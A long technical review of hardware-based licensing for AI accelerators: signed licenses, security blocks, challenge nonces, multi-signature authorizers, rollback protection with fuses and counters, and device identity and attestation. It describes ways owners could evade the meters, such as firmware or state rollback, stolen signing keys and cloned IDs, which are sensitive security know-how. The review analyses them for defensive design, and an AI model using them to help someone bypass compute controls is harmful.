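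Petrie estimates that each block would need under 40,000 transistors. A compact circuit for checking signatures accounts for most of these, with about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, and the random number generator adds very little. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This estimate excludes the connections that carry nonces and licenses to and from the blocks. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and that a faulty one could stop a legitimate customer's work.

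#### The case for redundancy

Petrie argues for the design on the grounds that each block that still works can spoil the calculation, so an attacker has to defeat one block after another without breaking the chip. Placing the security transistors beside the logic they control makes this harder, because trying to alter one could damage the other.

Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must get past every block, and in another that a majority would be enough. Suppose an attack has a 99.9% chance of working on each block, and each attempt is independent. The attacker would defeat all 10,000 blocks on about one chip in 22,000, but would defeat a majority on practically every chip.

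Which case applies depends on whether the chip can do useful work while some blocks are still locked. Chipmakers often sell chips with faulty sections turned off, so an attacker might be able to give up some sections and use the rest. The argument is therefore strongest for blocks that control something the whole chip needs, such as the routes that carry data between sections.

#### Faults that all the blocks share

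The calculation above also assumes that the blocks fail independently. They might not, since the simplest way to make 10,000 blocks is to copy one design.

If that design contained a logic error that made it accept a certain kind of invalid license, every block on every chip would accept it, and an attacker wouldn't have to tamper with the hardware. This is the easy, general attack that Rohlf warns about. The error would be harder to fix than a firmware bug because it would be in the circuitry.

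Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks could use different signature methods, and others could replace the random number generator with a stored counter. He also describes a block with no cryptography, which shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer. Each license must contain 50 of those bits, which the block selects at random. After 100 licenses, an attacker might know half the secret and would then need about 2^25 guesses to forge a license. At one guess per second, this would take about a year, a useful but temporary delay.

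Mixing designs would help a lot if the chip can't function without blocks of every type. Otherwise, an attacker who finds an error in the most common type might unlock enough of the chip to use it. Petrie also suggests making several physical layouts of the same design. That could make physical tampering harder but wouldn't protect against an error in the logic, since every layout would contain it.

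A stolen signing key is just as serious, because whoever has it can produce valid licenses for every block that trusts it, however many the chip has. Petrie recommends requiring several signatures and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using batch keys conflicts somewhat with his plan to build the public key into the circuit, because each new key would require a change to the template used in manufacturing. Chips already sold couldn't switch to a new key. Giving different blocks on the same chip keys from different authorizers might work better, since a thief would then need several keys to unlock the chip.

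An attacker might also find a useful path through the chip that no block controls. A program restricted to that path would run without a license, even with every block intact. Ten thousand blocks on an H100 would mean one for every eight million transistors, which leaves plenty of circuitry between them. Where the blocks are placed could therefore matter more than how many there are. Petrie wants auditors to examine the layout and confirm that several blocks control every path for data and computation.

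Redundancy therefore protects well against someone who physically alters chips one block at a time, but poorly against design mistakes or the loss of a key. Even against physical tampering it has a drawback because, as Ansari points out, the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

### Comparing the four placements

Ansari favors existing counters for cooperative domestic regulation in the near term and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. A chip could also use security blocks to enforce a license while a more accurate meter elsewhere counts operations. The longer estimates in the table come from Petrie and Aarne, who expect chips with built-in guarantee hardware to displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins work. The same range probably applies to security blocks.

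| Placement | Accuracy | Independence from the operator | Auditability | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | Within about one point of peak for hardware work in matrix tests; number format unknown | Low: an administrator can pause or forge readings | Moderate: auditors can run known workloads, but the circuits are proprietary | Available now |
| Firmware meter | Good for cycles; no better than the counters for operations | Moderate: evasion takes a bug, a stolen key or physical tampering | Low: proprietary code on a proprietary chip | About a year at best |
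| Guarantee processor with interlock | Good for data movement; untested for operations | High if the enclosure holds and its inputs are reliable | High: a small device with a published design | Sooner as an add-on; about 4 to 8 years if built in |
| Security blocks | Low: separate counts with no total | High against physical attacks on single blocks; low against shared faults | Moderate: auditors must check the layout and scan sample chips | Probably about 4 to 8 years |

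## How a signed license is checked and debited

Petrie's firmware design uses a license with four parts: the ID of the chip it applies to, a license number, the amount of work it allows, and the authorizer's signature over the other three. The file is probably a few hundred bytes. It doesn't have to be secret, because a copy is useless on any other chip. Petrie suggests that a regulator could sign the licenses and chipmakers could distribute them from their existing servers. He doesn't want chipmakers to decide who gets a license, since turning down a customer would be bad publicity for them.

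Other designs add more fields. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how people could govern AI agents, includes an expiry date as well as an amount, which it calls a budget. Petrie and Aarne would add the oldest firmware version the chip may run, so that owners couldn't keep renewing their licenses while ignoring updates.

### The four checks

After secure boot, a chip in Petrie's design follows roughly this procedure:

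```
at power-on:
    allowance = 0

whenever allowance is 0:
    stop all computation
    for each stored license, lowest number first:
        if  license.chip_id == this_chip.id
        and license.number > last_used_number
        and 0 < license.amount <= largest_permitted_amount
        and signature_is_valid(license, authorizer_public_key):
            last_used_number = license.number   (in protected memory)
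            allowance = allowance + license.amount
            resume computation and leave this loop
    if no license passes, request one and wait

while computing, at every check:
    allowance = max(0, allowance - cycles since the last check)
```

The first check compares the license's chip ID with the chip's own. Without this check, an owner could get one license and copy it to thousands of chips.

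The second requires a license number higher than any the chip has used before. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any number lower than the last one used. Taken literally, their version would accept an equal number, so an owner could use the latest license repeatedly. Requiring a higher number also forces the chip to use its stored licenses in order. If it used number 9 before number 8, it could no longer use number 8.

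The third check is that the amount is reasonable, for which Petrie gives the example that it shouldn't be negative. Since the license also needs a valid signature, this check mainly catches the authorizer's mistakes. The upper limit in the pseudocode is an addition to his design, and would catch an amount with extra zeros.

Finally, the chip checks the signature using the authorizer's public key. The signature covers the other three fields, so the check fails if anyone changes even one digit in them. Petrie puts the public key in the firmware, where the chipmaker's signature protects it from replacement.

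### A worked example

Suppose chip 4471 has already used license 6, and its owner has loaded licenses 7 and 8, each for 10^15 cycles. The chip runs at two billion cycles a second.

| Event | Last used number | Allowance (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| The chip powers on | 6 | 0 |
| License 7 passes all four checks, and the chip records its number | 7 | 0 |
| The chip adds the amount and starts work | 7 | 10^15 |
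| Three days later | 7 | 4.8 × 10^14 |
| After 5.8 days, the chip halts and searches again | 7 | 0 |
| License 7 fails because its number is not above 7; license 8 passes | 8 | 10^15 |

The signature check would fail if the owner changed the amount in license 8 to 10^16, and the ID check would fail if the owner copied license 8 to chip 4472.

The chip records the license's number before it adds the amount to the allowance, and it should confirm that the record has reached memory before going further. Otherwise an owner who found a way to block the write could receive the allowance while the license still looked unused.

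If the power failed after three days, the owner would lose the remaining 4.8 × 10^14 cycles, or about 2.8 days of work. The chip would restart at zero and move on to license 8. Smaller licenses would reduce the loss. A license for 10^14 cycles lasts about 14 hours, but the owner would need ten times as many.

### How often the chip checks its allowance

Verifying a signature takes a fairly long calculation, but the chip does it only when it loads a license. Subtracting from the allowance and checking the result against zero takes almost no computation, so the chip can do it constantly. *Resourced Authority* makes the same split between a slow online process that decides on and signs licenses and a fast local process that counts usage against them.

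Accuracy alone doesn't require very frequent checks. A chip that checked once a second could overrun its license by at most two billion cycles, or 0.0002% of a 10^15-cycle license. Even with hourly checks, the overrun would be at most 0.72%.

The bigger problem with infrequent checks is that an owner might avoid them. If a chip checked hourly and allowed work to begin before the first check, its owner could restart it every 59 minutes and never need a license. The chip therefore has to check before it does any work, and then keep checking during work it can't avoid.

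Petrie doesn't name an operation to tie these checks to. One candidate is the start of each program that the host computer sends to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne guess that an accelerator might process ten of these programs a second, which would limit the overrun to around 200 million cycles. But an owner could write one program that runs for weeks without triggering another check. Memory reads are probably a better choice, because a large training run can't avoid them.

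If the chip stops only when the firmware sends a command, an attacker might be able to skip the license check and leave the rest of the chip running by crashing the management processor. It would be safer for the chip to need fresh permission before each batch of work, because then a crash would stop the chip.

The security blocks in the off-switch design go furthest in this direction, because the circuit that counts an operation also performs it. Petrie compares the design to a deadman's switch, which turns a machine off unless someone keeps it on. He prefers this approach to a remote "off" command because the command might never reach a chip in an unknown, shielded location with no internet connection.

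### Licenses signed in response to a challenge

In the procedure above, the authorizer can sign a license months before the chip uses it. In the off-switch design, the authorizer signs a license only after the chip requests one. Each security block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip sends to the authorizer, probably through the owner. The authorizer signs a license for that nonce and sends it back. The block accepts the license only if the signature is valid and the nonce is the one it just issued.

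An old license fails because it contains an old nonce. Repeats are possible in principle, but extremely unlikely. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, where every block receives two licenses a day for five years. That comes to about 3.7 × 10^12 licenses, and the chance that a new nonce matches any of them is around 10^-26. (The paper gives 10^-25 because it counts ten times too many licenses, which makes no practical difference.)

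This challenge mode doesn't require thousands of blocks. Petrie had already suggested a version of it for the firmware design, to be used on chips that lack secure memory to record used licenses.

| | Stored licenses | Challenge mode |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection while the chip works; licenses travel one way, in advance | Messages in both directions for every license, by any channel |
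| Chip memory | Protected permanent memory for the chip ID and last used number | No permanent record of used licenses if nonces are random, but a reliable random number generator |
| Authorizer | Needs each chip's ID and next license number; can sign many licenses at once | Has to answer every request, including after each restart |

The authorizer's workload also differs. A million chips using 10^15-cycle licenses at two billion cycles a second would together need two new licenses a second. In Petrie's example with 1,000 blocks per chip, the authorizer would have to sign about 23,000 a second. With the 10,000 blocks he proposes elsewhere, it would be 230,000. Computers could handle this, but the signing would have to be automatic and the keys always available, which would make the keys easier to attack.

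A random nonce also doesn't identify the chip that produced it. An owner could submit nonces from smuggled chips and claim they came from approved ones. The authorizer would still control the total amount of licensed work, but it would need each request to be signed with the chip's device key to know which chips were doing that work.

Challenge mode gives the authorizer tighter control. The owner can't collect a year's supply of licenses in advance, because the chip hasn't yet generated the nonces for them. But a legitimate owner then depends on the authorizer to respond quickly. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection or send the messages some other way, such as by satellite.

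### Licensing an isolated site

Stored licenses suit air-gapped sites, which have no outside network connection. The operator collects the chip IDs once and sends them to the authorizer from a computer outside the site. It can then carry the signed licenses in on a disk. At two billion cycles a second, each chip would need six 10^15-cycle licenses to cover a month, so a site with 10,000 chips would need 60,000. At a few hundred bytes each, they would take up about 20 megabytes.

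*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which chips check licenses offline and owners renew them when a connection or physical delivery is available. For more frequent renewals, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link whose hardware lets data travel only one way. Licenses could enter the site continuously, but no one could use the same link to send secrets out.

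That advantage disappears if the authorizer wants proof that the chips have used their earlier licenses, because the proof has to leave the site. The operator could have its security staff inspect the proof and then carry it out on a disk. The inspection would be fairly easy if the proof were a short report in a fixed format.

Nonces are harder to inspect for leaks, because encrypted data looks like random numbers. A compromised chip could disguise stolen information as nonces, and an inspector couldn't tell. Petrie estimates that challenge mode would require about 10 kilobytes of output and acknowledges that air-gapped sites may worry about leaks. If each chip sends 10 kilobytes, a site with 100,000 chips would send out a gigabyte every time it renewed its licenses. The estimate also looks low for the largest version of the design, since 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would take up 160 kilobytes.

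A power cut would be especially disruptive at an air-gapped site. Every block would restart with no allowance and a new nonce, so someone would have to carry the nonces out and the licenses back before work could resume. With stored licenses, the chips could load the next ones. Such a site would have good reason to prefer stored licenses, even though they need protected memory on the chip.

### Stolen signing keys

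In both modes, a thief with the authorizer's private key could sign unlimited licenses, and the chips couldn't detect the theft because the signatures would be genuine.

A thief could also use the key for sabotage. In the stored-license design, a chip that accepted a license with the highest possible number would reject every later one, since no number could be higher. The thief would need to load the license onto the chip, but malware on the host computer might be enough. Limiting how much the number can increase with each license would largely prevent this.

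One remedy is to keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages internally and is designed never to release the key. AWS's *Cryptographic Signing of Licenses* describes a similar existing service for software licenses. The service lists what a customer may use and signs the list with the software vendor's private key, which stays inside Amazon's key management system. The vendor's application can then check the signature offline.

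A security module makes the key hard to copy but doesn't prevent its misuse. An intruder who took over the computer that sends requests to the module could get false licenses signed until someone noticed. Petrie points out that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup gives a thief another copy to steal.

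Giving each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage from a stolen key only if the batches were fairly small. If an authorizer divided a million chips into 20 batches, one stolen key would still unlock 50,000 chips, and Petrie's stated aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more. Keeping each batch below that number would take more than 100 batches. The authorizer would also have to store the keys separately so that a thief couldn't take them all at once.

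In the firmware design, the chipmaker's signing key matters just as much, because whoever holds it could produce firmware that trusts a different authorizer.

### Requiring several signatures

The authorizer could instead be a group whose members each hold a key. Under a k-of-n rule, a chip stores n public keys and accepts a license only if at least k of the matching private keys have signed it. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for such a rule for firmware updates, and it would work equally well for licenses. The chip skips any signature from a signer who isn't on its list or has already been counted, verifies the rest, and accepts the message once it has counted k valid signatures.

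Take a 2-of-3 rule with three authorities, A, B and C, and a new license for chip 4471.

| Signatures on the license | Valid signers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Rejected |
| A, twice | 1 | Rejected |
| A and an unlisted authority, D | 1 | Rejected |
| A and B | 2 | Accepted |
| A, B and C | 3 | Accepted |

Both authorities have to sign the same license. If A signed for 10^15 cycles and B for 10^14, the chip would reject both versions. The next license also needs two signatures, so A can't renew a chip's permission alone, even if the chip is in A's territory. C can't stop the system by refusing to sign, because A and B can continue without it.

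The rule protects against both theft and loss. Suppose that over some period each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being lost, and that what happens to one key doesn't affect the others.

| Rule | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few keys remain |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14% |

In practice the risks could be linked. If all three authorities bought the same model of security module, one flaw might expose every key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would be worse, because it could work out the private keys from the public ones without breaking into anything. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend signature methods designed to resist quantum computers.

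#### When two authorities act against the third

Under the 2-of-3 rule, A and B can also work together against C. They could refuse to license chips in C's territory, and C couldn't license them alone. To be able to block a decision, a party needs n − k + 1 votes, which in this case is two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG series, argues that major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. (Its formula for a blocking share, n − k, is one vote too low.)

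However, if every decision needed all three signatures, any one authority could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to renew their licenses. The flexHEG proposal avoids this by requiring unanimity to change the rules but only a majority to extend the current ones. For licenses, this would mean that A, B and C must all approve any change to the terms, but any two can renew on the existing terms. This seems a sensible compromise, though two authorities could still threaten to withhold renewals from the third.

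A and B could also cheat in secret by signing extra licenses for a hidden data center, where the chips would accept them. C might never find out because, as Petrie and Aarne observe, proving that someone didn't sign a message is much harder than proving that they did, which takes only the signature. Proving the negative would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key.

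For firmware updates, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping each authority's key in a guarantee processor that gives every message it signs a serial number. If the authorities did the same for licenses and had to show each other everything they signed, C could spot a secret license from a gap in the numbers. This would work only if every copy of A's and B's keys, including the backups they need, followed the same numbering. Nobody has worked out the details, and O'Gara and colleagues list the issuing of licenses by several parties as a topic that still needs research.

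## Preventing reuse of spent licenses and restored counters

A chip can reject a spent license only if its firmware checks for reuse and the chip keeps a record of the licenses it has used. An owner could get around either safeguard by returning the chip to an earlier state, which security researchers call rollback. In firmware rollback, the owner loads older firmware that has no meter. In state rollback, the owner keeps the current firmware but restores an old copy of the chip's memory, so a spent license looks unused.

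### Old firmware

Secure boot doesn't prevent firmware rollback because, as NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* explains, an obsolete version's signature is still valid. The chip therefore also needs a ratchet, a minimum version number that can only increase.

NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes the ratchet on its Jetson devices, which are small computers for robots and similar machines. At startup, the device compares the firmware's version number with a number stored in hardware. If the firmware's number is lower, the device does not start. Otherwise the firmware loads, and if its number is higher, the device raises the stored number to match.

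The number is stored in fuses, tiny circuit elements that software can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Each new version burns one more fuse, and the main counter has 128 of them. Monthly updates would burn only 60 in five years, so fuses work well for firmware.

A chip may have a ratchet that isn't switched on. On Jetson devices, one of the ratchet updates is off until someone burns a separate opt-in fuse. Caliptra, the CHIPS Alliance's open-source security module for processors, includes a fuse that disables the version check. Petrie therefore wants owners to advance the ratchet when they install the licensing firmware, and each chip to report the new value in an attestation.

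Data-center chips have some protection of this kind. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that, for Secure AI users on servers with Hopper chips (the H100's generation), NVIDIA does not support downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. The hardware might still allow such a downgrade, though.

A ratchet also can't block a bad version that still meets the minimum. Suppose version 5 of the licensing firmware has a bug that lets owners skip the meter, and version 6 fixes it. A chip whose ratchet is still at 5 can run version 5 indefinitely. The authorizer could refuse to license the chip until it updates, but that won't stop a chip that no longer needs licenses.

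Nvidia made a mistake of this kind in 2021. It had limited its RTX 3060 graphics card to half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but then accidentally released a driver without the full limit. The cards accepted the driver because it was genuine and signed by Nvidia, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies had already spread, and Smith expected miners to be able to use them indefinitely. A few of the driver's other checks still worked, and it ran only on Windows, which large mining operations tended to avoid. A similar mistake in licensing firmware could be much more serious, since one release might unlock every chip that accepts it.

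Apple's phones use nonces as well as signatures. According to IAIK's *iOS Platform Security* (2023), a lecture from Graz University of Technology, the phone sends Apple its chip ID and a fresh nonce before it installs an operating system. Apple signs the system, the ID and the nonce together. A saved approval won't work later because the phone will have generated a different nonce, so Apple can stop approving a bad version without burning fuses. This doesn't remove that version from phones already running it, and an isolated data center using the same method would have to exchange messages with the authorizer for every installation.

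### Old memory

State rollback works even if the firmware is up to date and free of bugs. For example, a chip may have used license 6 and hold an unused license 7, which allows 10^15 cycles. The owner copies the chip's memory, then runs the chip for 5.8 days until license 7 is spent. The memory now records 7 as the last license used. The owner turns off the chip, writes the old copy back and restarts it. The chip reads 6 as the last license used and accepts license 7 again. The owner could run the chip for a year on one license by repeating this 62 times.

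If the chip signs its record with its device key, the owner can't change 7 to 6 by hand but can still restore the old copy, which the chip signed when 6 was the correct number. The signature shows that the chip wrote the record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the record is the latest one. Encrypting the record doesn't help either, since the owner can copy it without reading it.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely on SGX, an Intel feature that runs a program in a protected area that the operating system can't read. SGX can encrypt and authenticate data that a program saves to disk, but it can't verify that the data is current. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank account with a balance of 300. An attacker sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, emptying the account, then restarts the program with the first saved balance and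 sends another 100.

The standard solution is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) describes how it would protect a prepaid balance stored on the customer's device. At each purchase, the device raises the counter by one, and the merchant signs the new balance together with the new count. The next merchant checks the signature and rejects an old balance because its count doesn't match the counter.

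Sarmenta and colleagues also proposed "count-limited objects", such as a secret key that works only a set number of times. In *Offline Count-Limited Certificates*, they extended the idea to signed certificates whose conditions depend on counters that can't be decreased. A compute license is very similar, but it limits chip time instead of uses of a key.

The counter has to keep its value without power, never return to an earlier value, and handle requests one at a time so that two programs can't read the same count and both spend the same balance. The hard part for an AI chip is finding a counter that meets these conditions and lasts as long as the chip.

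### How many licenses the fuses allow

Petrie suggests burning a spare fuse for each new license, since the chip already relies on fuses for its firmware ratchet. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, and notes that the number on an H100 is unclear.

Using one fuse per license avoids a problem with ordinary binary counting, which has to turn some bits back to 0. Going from 3 to 4, for example, means changing 011 to 100, but burned fuses can't be reset, so the result would be 111, or 7. Trusted Firmware, an open-source project for secure device software, therefore assigns one fuse to each step. It says a 10-bit counter needs 1,024 fuses this way, although ten ordinary bits can hold any number up to 1,023. NVIDIA stores binary numbers in some fuses, but it burns them on the production line and software can't change them afterward.

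Five years is about 1,826 days. Dividing that by the number of fuses gives the shortest license length that would keep a chip running for all five years, if the chip uses every license in full.

| Fuse bits for licenses | Minimum length of each license |
|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days |
| 33 | 55 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 128 | 14 days |
| 255 | 7 days |
| 2,000 | 22 hours |

To cover five years with 100 spare bits, each license has to last at least 18 days, or about 3.2 × 10^15 cycles at two billion cycles a second. Petrie's sample license of 10^15 cycles would need 316 bits over the same period. Daily licenses would need 1,826, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000 in the off-switch paper.

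Existing designs suggest that 2,000 bits is a lot. The CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra's firmware version 128 bits, and the chipmaker Microchip documents a 255-bit counter for the same purpose. Those bits track firmware versions, so a license counter would need its own.

Fuses can also fail. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* notes that a faulty bit is far more likely to stay stuck at 0 than to flip to 1 by itself. A stuck bit would help a cheating owner, because the chip would fail to record a used license. The specification recommends keeping three copies of each version bit and treating the bit as burned if any copy is. Doing the same for licenses would reduce 100 spare bits to 33 usable ones and raise the minimum license length to 55 days.

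Long licenses use fewer fuses but weaken the authorizer's control. Someone who steals a chip just after it loads an 18-day license can use it for 18 days.

### What a power cut costs

A counter of used licenses doesn't record how much of the current license is left. Petrie's basic design keeps that amount only in volatile memory, so a power cut erases the rest of the license, but the owner has no saved balance to restore.

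The loss grows with the length of the license. If a data center with 10,000 chips uses 18-day licenses and loses power at a random moment, each chip loses nine days of licensed work on average, for a total of 90,000 chip-days. The authorizer could replace the lost licenses, but some owners would then report power cuts that never happened. The authorizer would need signed usage reports from before the cut to tell how much each chip had lost.

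Restarts use up fuses too. A chip that restarts on the first of every month would need two 18-day licenses a month, or 120 over five years, which is more than its 100 spare bits, so its licenses would have to last about a month instead. If the chip automatically loads a stored license each time it starts, malware could sabotage it by restarting it until it has no fuses left. The chip could then never accept another license.

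The volatile memory also needs some protection. If the allowance is in a separate memory chip, an attacker might be able to replace it with an older value while the accelerator is running. Apple guards against this in the Secure Enclave, the security processor in its phones, by storing a unique number with each block of memory and checking it when the processor reads the block. An allowance stored in a register inside the accelerator would be simpler to protect.

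### Rewritable counters

A counter in rewritable memory can support many more steps than fuses can. Many computers already have one in their Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) says TPM counters can be incremented about ten times a second and last for 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. The SGX counters that Matetic and colleagues tested took 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment and wore out after 1.05 million writes.

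These limits are a serious problem for a busy bank but hardly matter for licensing. Over five years, 1.05 million writes allow one every two and a half minutes, and even the weakest TPM in that range allows one about every nine minutes. A chip could therefore save its remaining allowance regularly and resume from the saved value after a power cut.

The chip should deduct the next two and a half minutes from the allowance, save the result and raise the counter before it does the work. If it saved the lower allowance only after the work, the owner could cut the power just before each save, and the chip would restart every time with the old allowance. Deducting first means the owner would lose at most two and a half minutes in a power cut, compared with days under the volatile design.

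Power can also fail during a save. If the counter has risen but the new record hasn't reached memory, the chip will reject its only genuine record and the owner will lose the entire allowance. Trusted Firmware handles this with three counters. The device raises one before it writes the record and the other two afterward. If the counters differ at the next startup, the device can detect the interrupted save and, in some cases, safely accept the previous record.

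The counter's location matters as much as its lifespan. Intel stored the SGX counters in flash memory outside the processor, and Matetic and colleagues found that removing a battery from the motherboard or reinstalling Intel's software deleted them all. A license meter that treated a missing counter as zero would accept every old license again. To prevent this, the meter would have to stop when the counter was missing. That would protect the authorizer, but an honest owner whose battery died would have to wait for help.

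An accelerator could also store its allowance in replay-protected memory. According to *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting cloud data, the eMMC standard for flash storage has included this kind of memory since version 4.4. The memory shares a secret key with the processor and keeps its own count of writes. Each write has to include the current count and a code made with the key, so the memory rejects a recorded copy of an earlier write. The accelerator would then depend on a second component and the connection between them.

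Matetic and colleagues proposed keeping the counters on other machines. In their system, ROTE, each machine sends its latest count to a group of others and retrieves it from them after a restart. This took only one or two milliseconds on a local network and avoided the wear on flash memory. An attacker can roll back a machine only by resetting every machine in the group to its starting state. That is a strong guarantee if the machines have different owners, but the owner of a licensed data center may control all of them. The group would have to include machines run by the authorizer or another outside party, and the chips would then need an external connection.

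Even a sound counter doesn't help if the program uses it carelessly. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 applications and found 14 in which an attacker could run several copies of the program on one machine and exploit the differences between them. Three of the 14 already used monotonic counters to prevent rollback. A software meter could have the same weakness if two copies loaded the same allowance and both started work before either raised the counter. Deducting the allowance in advance would prevent this, provided the chip lets only one copy claim each count. The researchers also point out that hardware counters aren't available for SGX in the cloud, so a cloud provider couldn't build a meter on them.

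### Fresh nonces

Challenge mode prevents state rollback if the allowance is also volatile, because the chip then has no permanent record for an owner to restore.

The scheme's security depends on nonces not repeating. In Petrie's example of a billion security blocks that each receive two licenses a day for five years, the chance that a new nonce matches any of the 3.65 × 10^12 past licenses is about 1 in 10^26. An attacker could restart the blocks to get new nonces, but even with every past license saved, a match would take about 9 × 10^25 attempts on average. A billion blocks each producing one nonce a second would need around three billion years to make that many attempts.

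A faulty random number generator is a much more realistic danger. Suppose an attacker could make one block's generator produce only about a million different nonces. After five years, the attacker would have up to 3,650 old licenses for that block and would need only about 290 restarts, on average, to get a nonce that matches one of them. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, so that the attacker would have to control all of them.

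Petrie also proposes that some blocks do without randomness and build each nonce from the block's ID and a count of the licenses it has used. Each of these blocks needs 2,000 bits for daily licenses, so a chip with 1,000 of them would need two million. He would store the count in antifuses, which also change only once but need a high voltage from outside the block. An attacker who cut off that voltage could freeze the count, making the block repeat its last nonce and accept the same license again. To prevent this, the block could refuse a license until it has confirmed that the new bit is set. Cutting the voltage would then only stop the chip from accepting licenses.

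## Giving each chip an identity that cannot be copied

A license names one chip, but Petrie warns that this gives no protection if owners can easily change a chip's ID. An owner who gave 10,000 chips the same ID could get about 58,000 days of chip time from a license meant to allow 5.8 days.

The ID has to be permanent, but it doesn't have to be secret, and the owner needs to read it to request a license. Fuses are a natural place to store it, but anyone who can burn more of them could change an ID of 0101 to 0111, so the factory has to lock them after writing the ID. For chips without an ID, Petrie suggests generating a random one and storing it in secure memory.

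A permanent ID is enough for a chip that checks stored licenses by itself. A remote authorizer needs proof of the chip's identity, because any computer can claim to be chip 4471. The chip can provide this proof with a device key, a secret key that no other chip has. The authorizer sends a nonce, the chip signs it, and the authorizer checks the signature with the public key on file for chip 4471.

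According to *Identities and Root Keys*, OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, gives each chip a plain identifier for tracking it through manufacturing and a separate cryptographic identity that incorporates the identifier.

### How a chip gets its key

The factory can create a device key elsewhere and copy it onto the chip, or the chip can generate the key itself. O'Gara and colleagues consider the second method more secure. If the factory creates the key, it has to delete its own copy, and the authorizer has to trust that it did.

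Caliptra, the open-source security module, stores the chip's secret in fuses. CHIPS Alliance lists a 512-bit fuse field for this "unique device secret", from which the chip derives its keys. The fuses hold the secret in scrambled form, so reading them alone does not reveal it.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, lets a chip generate its key by measuring tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can control, so the key doesn't have to be stored. A common type uses ordinary memory cells, each of which tends to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The pattern differs from chip to chip, but on any one chip it is stable enough to produce the same key each time after some error correction.

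An attacker who scans a switched-off chip therefore finds no stored key. But the chip has to recreate the key to use it, and Petrie and Aarne point out that probes or lasers might then read it from the chip's wires and registers. A PUF made from memory cells also does not protect the meter from tampering. Some designs build the PUF into an enclosure around the chip, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key.

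#### Tying the key to the firmware

A device key is of little use if altered firmware can sign with it. DICE, an industry standard, addresses this by including the firmware in the calculation of the chip's identity. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines a value that depends on both the chip's secret and the first code it measures:

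CDI = f(UDS, H(code))

where UDS is the unique device secret, H(code) is a short fingerprint of the code, f is a function that nobody can practically reverse, and CDI is the resulting "compound device identifier". The chip can derive signing keys from the CDI. If someone changes the code, the CDI changes too, and the chip can no longer produce the keys that belonged to the approved version.

Nvidia uses DICE in its BlueField-3 network processor. According to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory installs one certificate in write-protected memory. At each startup, the device generates further certificates containing fingerprints of its hardware configuration and firmware. It signs its reports with the private key for the last certificate, so a verifier can see which firmware was running.

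The chip should also hide its secrets from its own software, since firmware often has bugs. OpenTitan's *Key Manager HWIP Technical Specification* describes a dedicated circuit that can pass keys directly to other hardware without showing them to software. An attacker who took over the firmware might still get the chip to sign false statements, but would find it harder to take the key and use it elsewhere.

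#### Who vouches for the key

A signature from an unknown key proves nothing about the chip that made it, so the manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to one of its devices. For one of its network switches, NVIDIA uses a chain of authorities. A root authority certifies an intermediate one, which certifies an authority for each factory, and the factory authorities certify individual devices. A verifier that trusts the root can check any device's certificate by following the chain.

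The factory is a weak point because a thief who stole its certifying key could issue a genuine-looking certificate to software. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* covers how to program the fuses and certificate but leaves the security of the factory's systems to others. If each factory had its own key, a manufacturer could at least revoke a stolen one without invalidating every chip it has ever made.

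The owner can sometimes certify a key too. In OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the chipmaker endorses a "Creator Identity" during manufacturing, and the chip generates a separate "Owner Identity" when its ownership changes. An authorizer should rely on the Creator Identity, because the owner is the one being checked. This works less well for companies such as Google that design their own accelerators, because they are both creator and owner.

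Rival governments might not trust the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party to an agreement could monitor production and publish its own table of device public keys. Anyone could then compare the tables and investigate any chip that appeared in only some of them.

### What an attestation confirms

Nvidia's data-center chips can already produce attestations. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that its verification software returns, including these:

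| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The report contains the verifier's nonce | Someone replaying an old report |
| The signature is valid | Someone altering the report |
| The certificate chain is valid | A key that Nvidia never certified |
| No certificate in the chain is expired or revoked | A key that Nvidia no longer trusts |
| The firmware measurements match reference values | Altered or unexpected firmware |
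| Debug features are off | Engineering tools that might expose or change the chip's state |

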